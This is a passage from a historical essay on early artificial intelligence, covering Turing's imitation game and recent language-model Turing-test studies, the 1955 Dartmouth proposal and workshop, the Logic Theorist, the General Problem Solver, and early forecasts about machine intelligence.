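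On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast Turing's lecture *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He compared programming a computer to behave like a brain with writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, where the writer has too little paper and wouldn't know what to write anyway. He still thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult" to guess whether a man was answering. He said that the danger of machines thinking better than we do, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium". He added that even if we could keep such machines in their place, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

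In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, Jefferson, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and Max Newman, the mathematician who had started the Manchester computer project. In this version of the test, a jury of people who are not experts on machines questions one player at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. The machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jurors, and it may use tricks such as pausing before it answers or misspelling words. Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

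Copeland thinks this prediction concerns a harder test than the 1950 forecast did. The two are compatible, since a machine that passes as human for five minutes in 30% of games may still be far from convincing a jury. The 1951 remark is harder to reconcile with the other two. "Extremely difficult" sounds like nearly full success, yet Turing expected it about fifty years sooner than he would eight months later. He was probably guessing at the date each time.

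In the same discussion, Braithwaite objected that a machine can easily learn to adjust to one chosen feature of its surroundings, but people adjust to almost any feature, depending on what interests them, so a machine would need something like appetites. Turing hoped for a snowball effect, in which a machine learning one thing would also learn how to learn, and its teachers would find it doing things they had planned to teach later. If that didn't happen, he said, something was lacking in the machine. GPT-3's ability to translate without being taught to is a fair example of this effect.

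### Did Turing expect anyone to run the test?

Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues on historical grounds that the imitation game is a thought experiment, an imagined case that clarifies an idea, rather than a practical benchmark. Several facts support this. Turing asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well at the game, and he changed the rules each time he described it. His friend Robin Gandy remembered the 1950 paper as propaganda to make philosophers and scientists take machine intelligence seriously, and said Turing giggled as he read parts of it aloud.

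But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described", and he asked what steps people should take now for the experiment to succeed. So the game was a thought experiment in 1950, but he expected somebody to carry it out later. Gonçalves makes the stronger case on whether the game was a target. Turing's target was a machine that could compete in every intellectual field, and the game was a way to find out whether anyone had built one.

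Shannon and McCarthy raised another difficulty in 1956. Imagine a machine with a huge table that lists a suitable reply to everything a questioner could say at each point in a conversation. It would pass Turing's test just by looking up replies. Copeland answers that this would refute a definition of thinking, which has to hold in every imaginable world, but that Turing offered only a criterion for machines people might really build. Nobody can build the table because there are too many possible conversations. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts of a thousand characters.

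### Language models take the test

In the test's early decades, programs mostly relied on tricks. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, matched patterns in what people typed and replied with stock phrases, imitating a psychotherapist. Language models imitate people more convincingly. In a 2023 online game with over 1.5 million players, people chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. When it was a bot, they guessed correctly only 60% of the time.

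*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of California San Diego with three players, as in Turing's game. Its first results circulated in 2025. Each questioner chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine at once, then picked the one they thought was human. The conversations lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a separate replication. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part, some of them students at the university and others paid volunteers from the internet. In some games, the researchers gave the model a "persona" prompt, telling it to adopt a particular human character and way of writing. The table shows how often questioners picked the machine as the human.

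| System | With persona prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA (1960s) | not reported | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | not reported | 21% |

Random guessing would identify the machine half the time. When the models were given the right prompt, questioners did no better than that against LLaMa and worse against GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen used chance as their standard, whereas Turing would have compared the machine's success at fooling questioners with that of a man pretending to be a woman. Jones and Bergen's standard is probably stricter, because it leaves the questioner no advantage over guessing.

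Turing's forecast was easier to meet. Even without the persona prompt, questioners chose correctly only 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 62% against LLaMa, below his limit of 70%. The forecast came true about 25 years late, on far bigger machines. LLaMa has 405 billion adjustable values, which would take 400 times the storage Turing allowed even at one binary digit each. He had also thought that computers probably needn't get any faster. But LLaMa uses all of these values for each word or piece of a word it writes, and a machine doing a thousand multiplications a second would take about thirteen years to produce one.

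The table is also relevant to the complaint that the test rewards deception rather than intelligence. Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models". ELIZA, which understands nothing, scored about as well as GPT-4o, which can explain a contract or write a working program. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when it was given a character to play, although its knowledge was the same. Bergen says that the models won by making the kinds of mistake a person makes, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is. Turing would not have been surprised that a machine had to hide its skill at arithmetic, but he seems not to have expected such hiding to become the main difficulty.

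The defenders reply that nobody can keep up a deception about poetry, chess and train times without knowing about them. This is a good argument if the questioner can probe for as long as it takes, but it is much weaker for five minutes of chat, in which most questioners cover only a few subjects. The San Diego students did slightly better than the internet volunteers, possibly because they could ask about places and experiences they shared with the human player, so well-chosen questions may still help.

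Researchers later tried the test in other settings. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finnish, in a small study that 36 people completed in May 2026. Judges sent each question to a person and a model, chose between the two answers, and gave a reason for each choice. Machines did worse in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges who heard recorded dialogues recognised those between a person and a machine 84% of the time. Turing had excluded voices from the game as irrelevant to thinking, so this result reflects how the machines sound more than how well they think.

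These results do not settle whether the models have the breadth that Turing wanted the conversation to sample. Passing the test shows that a machine can hold an ordinary conversation on whatever a stranger brings up, which no task-specific program had managed. Failing without a persona prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks breadth, since judges may identify it as a machine because it knows too much. It is better to test how much a general-purpose program can do by giving it work without having it pose as a human, then checking the results.

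Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, divided the imitation of humans into six tasks, including conversation, captioning pictures, associating words and estimating colours. They ran 72,191 tests on 37 AI systems, with 1,916 human judges. Unlike a single verdict on a conversation, separate scores can show where machines still differ from people. But the judges no longer choose the subject, so six task-specific programs could in principle do as well as one general-purpose program.

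## The Dartmouth proposal of 1955: intelligence divided into problems

Turing's paper had little to do with the start of AI research in the United States. McCarthy (1989), in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that in about 1979 he asked a panel on the field's history who had read the paper early in their work, and nobody had. The Americans began from a funding proposal that McCarthy wrote with Minsky, Shannon and Rochester, dated 31 August 1955. McCarthy was then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, Minsky had a research fellowship at Harvard, Shannon worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and Rochester managed information research at IBM.

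In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support a two-month study by ten men the following summer. The study would be based on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. McCarthy and his colleagues thought that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in "one or more of these problems" in a summer.

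### Seven problems

They then listed seven aspects of "the artificial intelligence problem".

| Topic | What the four men wanted |
|---|---|
| Automatic computers | Programs that make full use of the computers people already had |
| Using a language | A precise version of the idea that much of thinking is handling words by rules, including rules for guessing |
| Neuron nets | A theory of how to arrange imaginary, simplified nerve cells so that they form concepts |
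| Size of a calculation | A measure of how much work a calculation takes, to tell efficient methods from trying every answer |
| Self-improvement | Further study of schemes by which a machine could improve itself |
| Abstractions | A classification of the kinds of abstraction, and ways for a machine to form them from its senses and other data |
| Randomness and creativity | A fuller version of the guess that creative thinking is competent thinking plus some randomness, with intuition to guide it |

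The fourth topic, the size of a calculation, is less a feature of intelligence than a tool for dealing with the combinatorial explosion. The study of such measures later became a large part of theoretical computer science. The second topic, the use of language, includes a definite idea of generalisation, in which a person admits a new word along with rules about how sentences containing it imply, or follow from, other sentences. Someone who admits the word "mammal", for instance, can go from "a whale is a mammal" to "a whale feeds its young on milk". McCarthy and his co-authors conceded that nobody had worked out any examples.

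The proposal's conjecture contains the general aim, but its promise for the summer is progress on separate problems. Even if someone could build a separate machine to simulate each feature of intelligence, it wouldn't follow that anyone could build one machine with all of them. A universal machine could store all the programs, but someone would still have to make them work together, and none of the seven topics is about that. Self-improvement and abstraction come nearest, since a machine that was good at both might do some of that work itself.

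In the proposal, general intelligence is therefore the combined result of solving the seven problems, not a harder eighth problem. The four men never described a machine with a person's range of abilities, and they gave no date for one. The closest they came was a remark that a "truly intelligent machine" would probably improve itself.

They wrote that computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Turing had thought much the same. The evidence as of 2026 suggests that this was wrong, or at least badly incomplete. According to Brooks, no computer of the time had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory. LLaMa, one of the models in the San Diego test, needs roughly ten million times as much. A better program might need far less, but nobody has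 found one that could hold an open-ended conversation using only the memory of a 1955 computer.

### Four plans for the summer

Each of the four also described his own planned research, and these descriptions show more clearly than the joint statement how general their ambitions were.

Shannon proposed two topics. The first was to apply information theory to computers and brains, for example to find out how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. The second was to design a series of mathematical environments, each a little more complex than the last, with a model brain to suit each. He reasoned that any animal or machine can cope with only a limited range of surroundings, and that even the human brain adapts to the simpler parts first. He noted that people who discussed mechanised intelligence usually thought of the most advanced activities, such as proving theorems or playing chess. He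 had done so himself in 1950, but now he wanted to start with simpler ones.

Minsky thought it was not difficult to design a machine that learns by trial and error from signals of success and failure. But such a machine makes painfully slow progress in complicated surroundings unless it can form abstractions about what it senses and what its own movements do. If the two kinds of abstraction fitted together, the machine could predict how an action would change what it sensed. It would in effect contain a model of its surroundings, and could test solutions in the model before trying them in the world.

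Rochester wanted machines to show originality in solving problems. He adopted the psychologist Kenneth Craik's suggestion that thinking consists of building little "engines" in the brain that predict the world by imitating it. He reasoned that when a problem has resisted every reasonable attempt, the engine must be slightly wrong, and the thinker needs a hunch. Rochester thought randomness could supply hunches if something controlled it. A computer that made up a random instruction every 10,000 steps, he pointed out, would produce chaos and then probably stop. He saw two approaches, copying whatever the brain does or writing a program for some class of real problems that call for originality. He had mostly tried the first for about five years and planned to try the second next, on a limited class of problems.

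McCarthy chose to study language. English speakers can argue concisely, make conjectures, and talk about themselves and their progress on a problem, but no formal language at the time allowed all of this. He hoped to construct one that did, with built-in notions such as physical object and event, and then program a machine to use it in learning to play games well "and do other tasks".

None of the four planned to write a chess program or a translation program. Shannon's and Minsky's ideas about environments were the most general of the plans, because they concerned how a machine could deal with any surroundings, though both men would have begun with very simple ones. McCarthy intended his language for every subject, with games as an early trial. Rochester's plan was the narrowest, covering one ability and a restricted set of problems. The well-defined tasks mostly came from Newell and Simon,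 who sent four pages of their own in March 1956. Brooks lists chess and theorem proving among their topics, along with theories of how machines might learn.

### What happened in 1956

McCarthy and his colleagues asked for $13,500, though their budget items add up to $13,000. The Rockefeller Archive Center records that the Rockefeller Foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, called the grant "a modest gamble" on a field that was still hard to grasp. *Animo nullius* (Penn, 2023), a history of the rhetoric of early AI, adds that Morison urged the organisers to include psychologists, partly to keep the others from speculating too wildly about the brain, but none came.

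The best record of the workshop is the notebooks of Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher trained in physics who worked on prediction. His wife, Grace Solomonoff, drew on them and on the notes of another participant, Trenchard More, for *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. The workshop met on the top floor of the mathematics building for about eight weeks, from around 18 June to 17 August. McCarthy had told the foundation to expect eleven people, six of them for the whole period, but only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Ray listed twenty people who came at some point, many for a day or less, and between three and eight attended on a typical day.

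McCarthy wanted a joint project, and on 7 August he asked others about working on chess. Ray Solomonoff noted that Shannon was interested but doubted that chess had much to do with the problem, Rochester was willing if there was nothing better, and Minsky was "very much against". In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy wrote that there was "no real joint work" and that people who already worked on AI mostly carried on as before.

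The notebooks also record an early argument about whether to work on narrow problems. McCarthy favoured going deep into a specific problem. Ray Solomonoff objected that a program that improved itself by working within one system of logic would learn facts about that system that probably wouldn't help it with, say, trigonometry. He wanted to work lightly on many problems that people can solve, to find out what those problems have in common. Most of the others preferred limited, well-defined subjects, but some chose them for general reasons. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who was writing a program that learned to play checkers, struck Solomonoff as entirely interested in learning and not so much in checkers.

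In his closing assessment, Solomonoff counted an idea of "how poor most thought in this field is" among the things of value he had gained. But he conceded that the others might eventually invent a thinking machine "simply by working more and more interesting special problems". This approach is close to Turing's direct method of 1948, and it likewise does not explain how work on special problems would lead to a general machine.

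### The Logic Theorist

Newell and Simon came to Dartmouth for only a few days, but they brought the one substantial working program that reasoned. Samuel's checkers player was the only other program with results to report. They had written their program, the Logic Theorist, with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In January 1956 Simon had told his students, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine", meaning that they had worked through a reasoning program on paper.

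The program proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. If replacing variables in an axiom or earlier theorem produced that statement, the proof was finished. Otherwise the program looked for a known statement of the form "A implies B" in which B matched its goal, and took A as its new goal. When the goal was "A implies C" and the program already had "A implies B", it could try to prove "B implies C" instead. Each goal could lead to several others, so the attempts formed a tree, and the program used heuristics to discard branches that looked unpromising. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems that Newell, Shaw and Simon tried it on.

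The Logic Theorist was a task-specific program, but its inventors valued it as evidence that the same sort of search underlies human problem solving in general. They tried to show this with their next program, the General Problem Solver.

### Why "artificial intelligence"

McCarthy named the summer project "artificial intelligence". He had a vague feeling of having heard the phrase before, he told Nilsson in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), but never managed to trace it. He and Shannon had earlier collected papers for a book, and Shannon, who did not want to seem arrogant, ruled out any title that hinted at machine intelligence. They called it *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian, and too few were about intelligence. He wrote in *The Dartmouth Conference* that he chose a more explicit name for the summer project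 because he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast".

McCarthy also wanted to get away from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He thought its concentration on feedback in analog devices was misguided, and he didn't want to have to accept Wiener as a "guru" or argue with him.

The name "artificial intelligence" came without a definition. One appeared later, on a mailing list that McCarthy circulated after the workshop, which described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. This definition makes humans the standard but doesn't require breadth, so Samuel's checkers program would already meet it.

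Historians have been skeptical of both the name "artificial intelligence" and the workshop. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, used unpublished archives to trace the workshop's origins. According to Penn, Kline found that the workshop did not launch the field, as its funding was halved, participants dropped out, and the topics sprawled. Penn himself criticizes the field's language. Minsky put quotation marks around machine "learning" in the early 1950s, but they had gone by the end of the decade, though no one had shown that machines learned in the ordinary sense. Penn thinks such words gave the field unearned authority, and he credits its growth more to corporate and military backing. In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes AI as a brand that researchers at a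 few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. The brand named a general goal and left room for many different topics.

McCarthy's recollections support Haigh surprisingly well. He wrote that when he and Minsky asked for an AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, they met enthusiasm "rather than a blank stare", which he credited partly to Dartmouth. Newell and Simon kept using the term "complex information processing" for some years. The name was a good slogan, but McCarthy was also sincere about it, and he spent the rest of his career on the general goal, beginning with his proposal for a program with common sense. The name let someone who worked only on checkers or geometry belong to a field whose stated subject was intelligence.

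### Human-level AI within a generation?

The proposal's conjecture covers all of intelligence, so anyone who believed it would expect a human-level machine to be possible. Popular accounts are therefore half right about the goal when they say, as they often do, that the workshop set out to build a machine as intelligent as a person within a generation. The plan for the summer was much smaller. McCarthy told the foundation in May 1956 that the group would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalisations, and he later said that they had considered human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks.

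Nothing in the proposal supports the date. The word "generations" occurs in it once, in Rochester's plan. He thought that either of his two routes to originality would probably succeed eventually, but that it was not clear "how many years or generations it would take". McCarthy's mistake was to suppose that a lot of smart people could make substantial progress in one summer, which he called "very much over optimistic" in the 2007 interview. The date probably comes from Minsky, who wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

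In an article for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, Hertog (2026) writes that McCarthy hoped to have a model of "such a machine" nearly ready to program by the summer of 1956, and implies that this machine would imitate the human mind. The sentence actually comes from Minsky's individual plan and refers to a machine that learns a model of its surroundings. Hertog also writes that research money dried up when the workshop failed to deliver, but the cuts came much later. According to Penn, the AI group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reportedly had an annual budget in the millions of dollars less than ten years after Dartmouth.

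## The General Problem Solver, 1957–1969

The Logic Theorist could only prove theorems in logic. In 1957 its inventors, Newell, Simon and Shaw, began a successor that they hoped would handle many kinds of problem with the same methods, and called it the General Problem Solver (GPS). Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, an early account, is dated 30 December 1958. GPS was also a theory of human thinking, so its designers compared its steps with what people said aloud while working on the same problems.

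### Keeping the method apart from the subject

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a program in two parts, a core and a "task environment" for each subject. The core contains no facts about any subject. It deals only with objects, operators that turn one object into another, and differences between objects. In logic, an object is an expression and an operator is a rule for rewriting it. In a river-crossing puzzle, an object is an arrangement of people on two banks and an operator is a trip in the boat. For each subject, people also gave GPS a "table of connections", which lists the operators likely to remove each kind of difference.

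GPS used these parts for means-ends analysis, which is finding a difference between the present state and the goal and choosing a step that reduces it. Newell and Simon liked the example of a parent who has to take a child to nursery school. The difference between home and school is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, so the parent has to contact the shop first.

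GPS had three kinds of goal, each with its own method.

| Goal | Method |
|---|---|
| Transform object A into object B | Compare A with B. If they differ, set a goal to reduce the difference, then a goal to transform the result into B |
| Reduce a difference between A and B | Find an operator in the table that affects this kind of difference, and set a goal to apply it to A |
| Apply an operator to A | Check whether A has the form that the operator needs. If it does, produce the new object. If not, set a goal to reduce that difference first |

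The methods call one another, so one problem grows into a tree of goals. The parent wants to drive the car, finds that it won't run, and now has the goal of getting a battery.

### A proof in ten goals

Newell's guide shows GPS working on a small logic problem. P, Q and R stand for any statements, and the task is to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" using a fixed set of rules.

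| | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transform "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" | R is on the left in one expression and on the right in the other, a difference in position |
| 2 | Reduce the difference in position | The table suggests a rule for swapping two sides. Its "or" version doesn't fit an "and" expression, but its "and" version does |
| 3 | Apply the swap to the whole expression | "(not-P implies Q) and R" |
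| 4 | Transform this into "(Q or P) and R" | The left halves differ, since "implies" joins one and "or" joins the other |
| 5 | Reduce the difference in the joining word | The table suggests the rule that "A implies B" becomes "not-A or B" |
| 6 | Apply this rule to the left half | "(P or Q) and R", because not-not-P is P |
| 7 | Transform this into "(Q or P) and R" | P and Q are in the wrong order |
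| 8 | Reduce the difference in position in the left half | The table suggests the swap again, and now the "or" version fits |
| 9 | Apply the swap to the left half | "(Q or P) and R" |
| 10 | Transform this into "(Q or P) and R" | No difference remains, so GPS has also reached goals 7, 4 and 1 |

The proof applies three rules in sequence. With twelve rules in the system, there are 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 possible sequences of three, and more if a program also tries each rule on parts of the expression. GPS went straight to the right three because it used the differences between the current expression and the goal to choose which rules to consider.

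Before goal 5, GPS also checked that it was making progress by comparing the new difference with the one in goal 2. Its programmers had ranked the differences by difficulty. Changing the joining word in one half ranked as easier than changing positions in the whole expression, so GPS went ahead. In a longer trace of the same problem, which the reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* takes from Newell and Simon's 1972 book, GPS first picks a rule that does not fit an "implies" expression. To make the rule fit, GPS would have to remove a difference no easier than the one it is already working on, so the check rejects that goal and GPS then finds the right rule.

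### What people had to supply

The core of GPS took up about 4,700 words of memory. The task environments, which people wrote by hand, took another 2,100 words for logic and 900 for the river puzzle. Newell's guide explains how to add a new subject, using trigonometric identities as the example. Someone would have to write routines to translate formulas into the program's internal form and back, a list of operators, a set of differences ranked by difficulty, a table of connections, and a routine for comparing two expressions. One operator, which made simplifications such as turning x + x into 2x, had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version. Even the choice of whether a minus sign joins two terms or belongs to one of them affected other parts of the program.

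Newell wrote that fitting a new problem to GPS "still requires an intimate knowledge" of how the program operates. He had chosen trigonometry because it was so similar to logic, and he expected chess or a quite different puzzle to be much harder to fit. The programmer therefore did a good part of the thinking before GPS started, by working out which differences from the goal mattered and which were hardest to remove.

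The river puzzle also shows how seriously Newell took GPS as a theory of human problem solving, because he adapted the program to match people in ways that solving the puzzle did not require. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on either bank. People who solved it by moving physical pieces remembered only the starting position, the current one and the previous one, so Newell wrote a special version of the top-level program that worked from the current position alone. People also tended to check only some of the banks for safety, so he provided several ways to specify which bank to check, and some combinations would miss illegal moves as people did.

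### Eleven tasks for one program

By the mid-1960s GPS had a core that was independent of subject, but it had run on few subjects. George Ernst, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Newell and Simon taught, set out to widen its range. Ernst and Newell published the results in 1969 in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*. They kept means-ends analysis and asked what it would take for the same methods to accept more kinds of problem, without trying to make GPS solve harder ones.

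Most of the changes concerned how GPS represented a problem. Earlier versions usually worked towards a definite object, such as "(Q or P) and R". In symbolic integration nobody knows the answer in advance, and the goal is any expression without an integral sign, so GPS needed a way to work towards a description. Each such change also affected the rest of the program, since the routines that compared objects and applied operators had to work on the new forms.

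The tasks are usually counted as eleven.

| Task | What GPS had to find |
|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals | A safe series of boat trips |
| Father and sons | A way for a father and two sons to cross a river in a boat too small for all three |
| Tower of Hanoi | A way to move a pile of discs between pegs, one at a time, with no disc on top of a smaller one |
| Monkey and bananas | How a monkey can use a box to reach fruit that hangs out of reach |
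| Water jugs | A way to measure two gallons with a five-gallon and an eight-gallon jug |
| Three coins | A way to make three coins show the same face in exactly three moves, turning over two each time |
| Bridges of Königsberg | A walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once |
| Letter series | The next letters in a pattern |
| Integration | The integral of a simple formula |
| Predicate calculus | A proof in a richer logic than that of the ten-goal example |
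| Parsing | The grammatical structure of a short sentence |

GPS solved all but the Königsberg problem, which the mathematician Leonhard Euler showed in the 1730s has no solution. GPS could fail to find a route, but it could not prove that none exists.

An adult can usually solve the puzzles in a few minutes, and the integrals belong in a first calculus course. In the water jug puzzle, for instance, filling the five-gallon jug twice and pouring it into the eight-gallon jug until that is full leaves two gallons. Ernst and Newell were testing how many kinds of problem GPS could handle, so easy tasks were a fair choice, but GPS never produced an answer that anybody needed. People also still had to choose the differences that GPS tried to reduce. In the Tower of Hanoi a good choice is "this disc is on the wrong peg", with the largest disc ranked as hardest, and anyone who has thought of that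 ranking can solve the puzzle without a computer.

The study supports only the claim that one fairly simple method can solve problems in logic, calculus and grammar, as well as carpentry-shop puzzles, if somebody describes them suitably. Ernst and Newell did not show that GPS could find those descriptions itself.

### Why generality costs power

GPS illustrates a trade-off that has shaped arguments about AI ever since. A method that has to work on every problem can use only what all problems have in common, so it cannot include a rule about the value of a queen, which helps only in chess. The more kinds of problem a method covers, the less specialized knowledge it can use, and the sooner the combinatorial explosion makes its search impractical.

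The Logic Theorist, for example, had failed on 14 of its 52 theorems, but a program by the logician Hao Wang proved them all in under five minutes. Wang's program used no heuristics. It relied on a procedure guaranteed to settle any statement in that simple kind of logic, but the procedure could not solve other kinds of problems, such as river-crossing puzzles. Generality also required more memory. GPS used 100 to 150 words of memory for each goal and had about 16,000 words of working space, so it could hold roughly a hundred goals before it had to move some to slower storage.

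Means-ends analysis also rests on the assumption that a solver can remove differences one by one without having to bring them back. This holds for the logic problem but not for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, where two people who have already crossed must row back together halfway through, which makes the position look worse. A program that must reduce the visible difference at every step gets stuck there.

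The trade-off applies to methods, so it does not rule out a general machine that falls back on a general method when none of its narrow ones fits. Newell spent the rest of his career on something like this. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he tried to overcome the inflexibility that kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of mind, and in his last decade he worked on a system called Soar. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, write that he pursued one question throughout his career, the nature of the human mind. The designers of DENDRAL took the opposite lesson from GPS and built narrow programs full of specialist knowledge.

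Language models have since weakened the trade-off. They use one method, predicting text, for every task, but they learn about particular subjects in training, so nobody has to write a table of connections for each. The trade-off still affects how much computing is needed and which programs get the best results on exact tasks. A dedicated chess program plays far better than a chat assistant working unaided and uses much less computing.

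### The forecasts

On 14 November 1957, before GPS had solved much, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the address as their joint work under the title *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon said that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that their abilities would grow quickly until, "in a visible future", the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

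Simon then made four forecasts for the next ten years. A digital computer would:

- "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
- "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".

And most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like.

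Unlike the four forecasts, the larger claim has no deadline. "Coextensive" describes the range of problems, so the claim would be true of a machine that tackled every kind of problem people tackle, even if it did many of them badly. On this view, machines become general gradually, by handling more and more kinds of problem until none is left.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in a letter to the journal that had printed the address. Simon and Newell (1958) replied in *Letter to the Editor*, summarizing his charge as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answering the three points in turn.

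Simon went further in the forecast people quote most often, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser doubts Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep an advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

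The doubt seems misplaced, because Simon separates what machines will be able to do "technologically" from what they will do "economically", and he leaves people only a comparative advantage. If a machine is a hundred times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at digging, it may be more profitable to use machines for bookkeeping and hire people to dig, although the machines are better at both. So the passage limits his forecast about jobs but not his sweeping forecast about ability. That forecast was wrong by decades, and machines in 2026 still cannot do most kinds of skilled manual work.

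In 1961 Minsky wrote, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." In 1967 he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The most extreme forecast attributed to him is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a rebuttal, and the article is unreliable in other ways. Its author, Brad Darrach, calls Turing "Ronald" and claims that a Stanford robot could explore the moon alone, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

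Minsky later said he had shared McCarthy's view that human-level AI would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of either man saying anything like this comes from the late 1970s and 1981, after the early optimism had faded, so this evidence is a poor guide to what Minsky thought in 1970.

Simon and Minsky were two of the field's leaders, but other researchers did not generally share their optimism. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

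### Chess and mathematics since 1957

In October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Progress was steady but slow. By about 1970 the strongest program was Mac Hack, by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Communications of the ACM puts at a rating of around 1600, the level of a good high school player. In 1997, thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining some 200 million positions a second. According to ChessBase, the best programs are now rated almost 4000, while no human player has reached 2900.

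Some early researchers thought that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought, but Deep Blue could only play chess. In 2017, Google's DeepMind introduced a more general program, AlphaZero. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

The theorem took about as long as the chess. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s, though few people outside the subject would have called it important. The results of 2026 are clearly important. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the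 number of points. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most famous open problem.

The forecast about music is harder to judge because it depends on critics' opinions. Psychologists still state most of their theories in words and statistics, so the forecast about psychology has failed.

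Simon and Newell's claim about range has come surprisingly close to the truth for problems that people can put in words, pictures or code. General-purpose assistants will attempt nearly any of these problems and do many well. Simon and Newell described widening the range by adding one kind of problem after another to programs like GPS, but it instead widened quickly once programs learned language.

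### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Shaw had begun GPS, asked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to look into the work. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had each had an early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. Two enthusiasts had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon.

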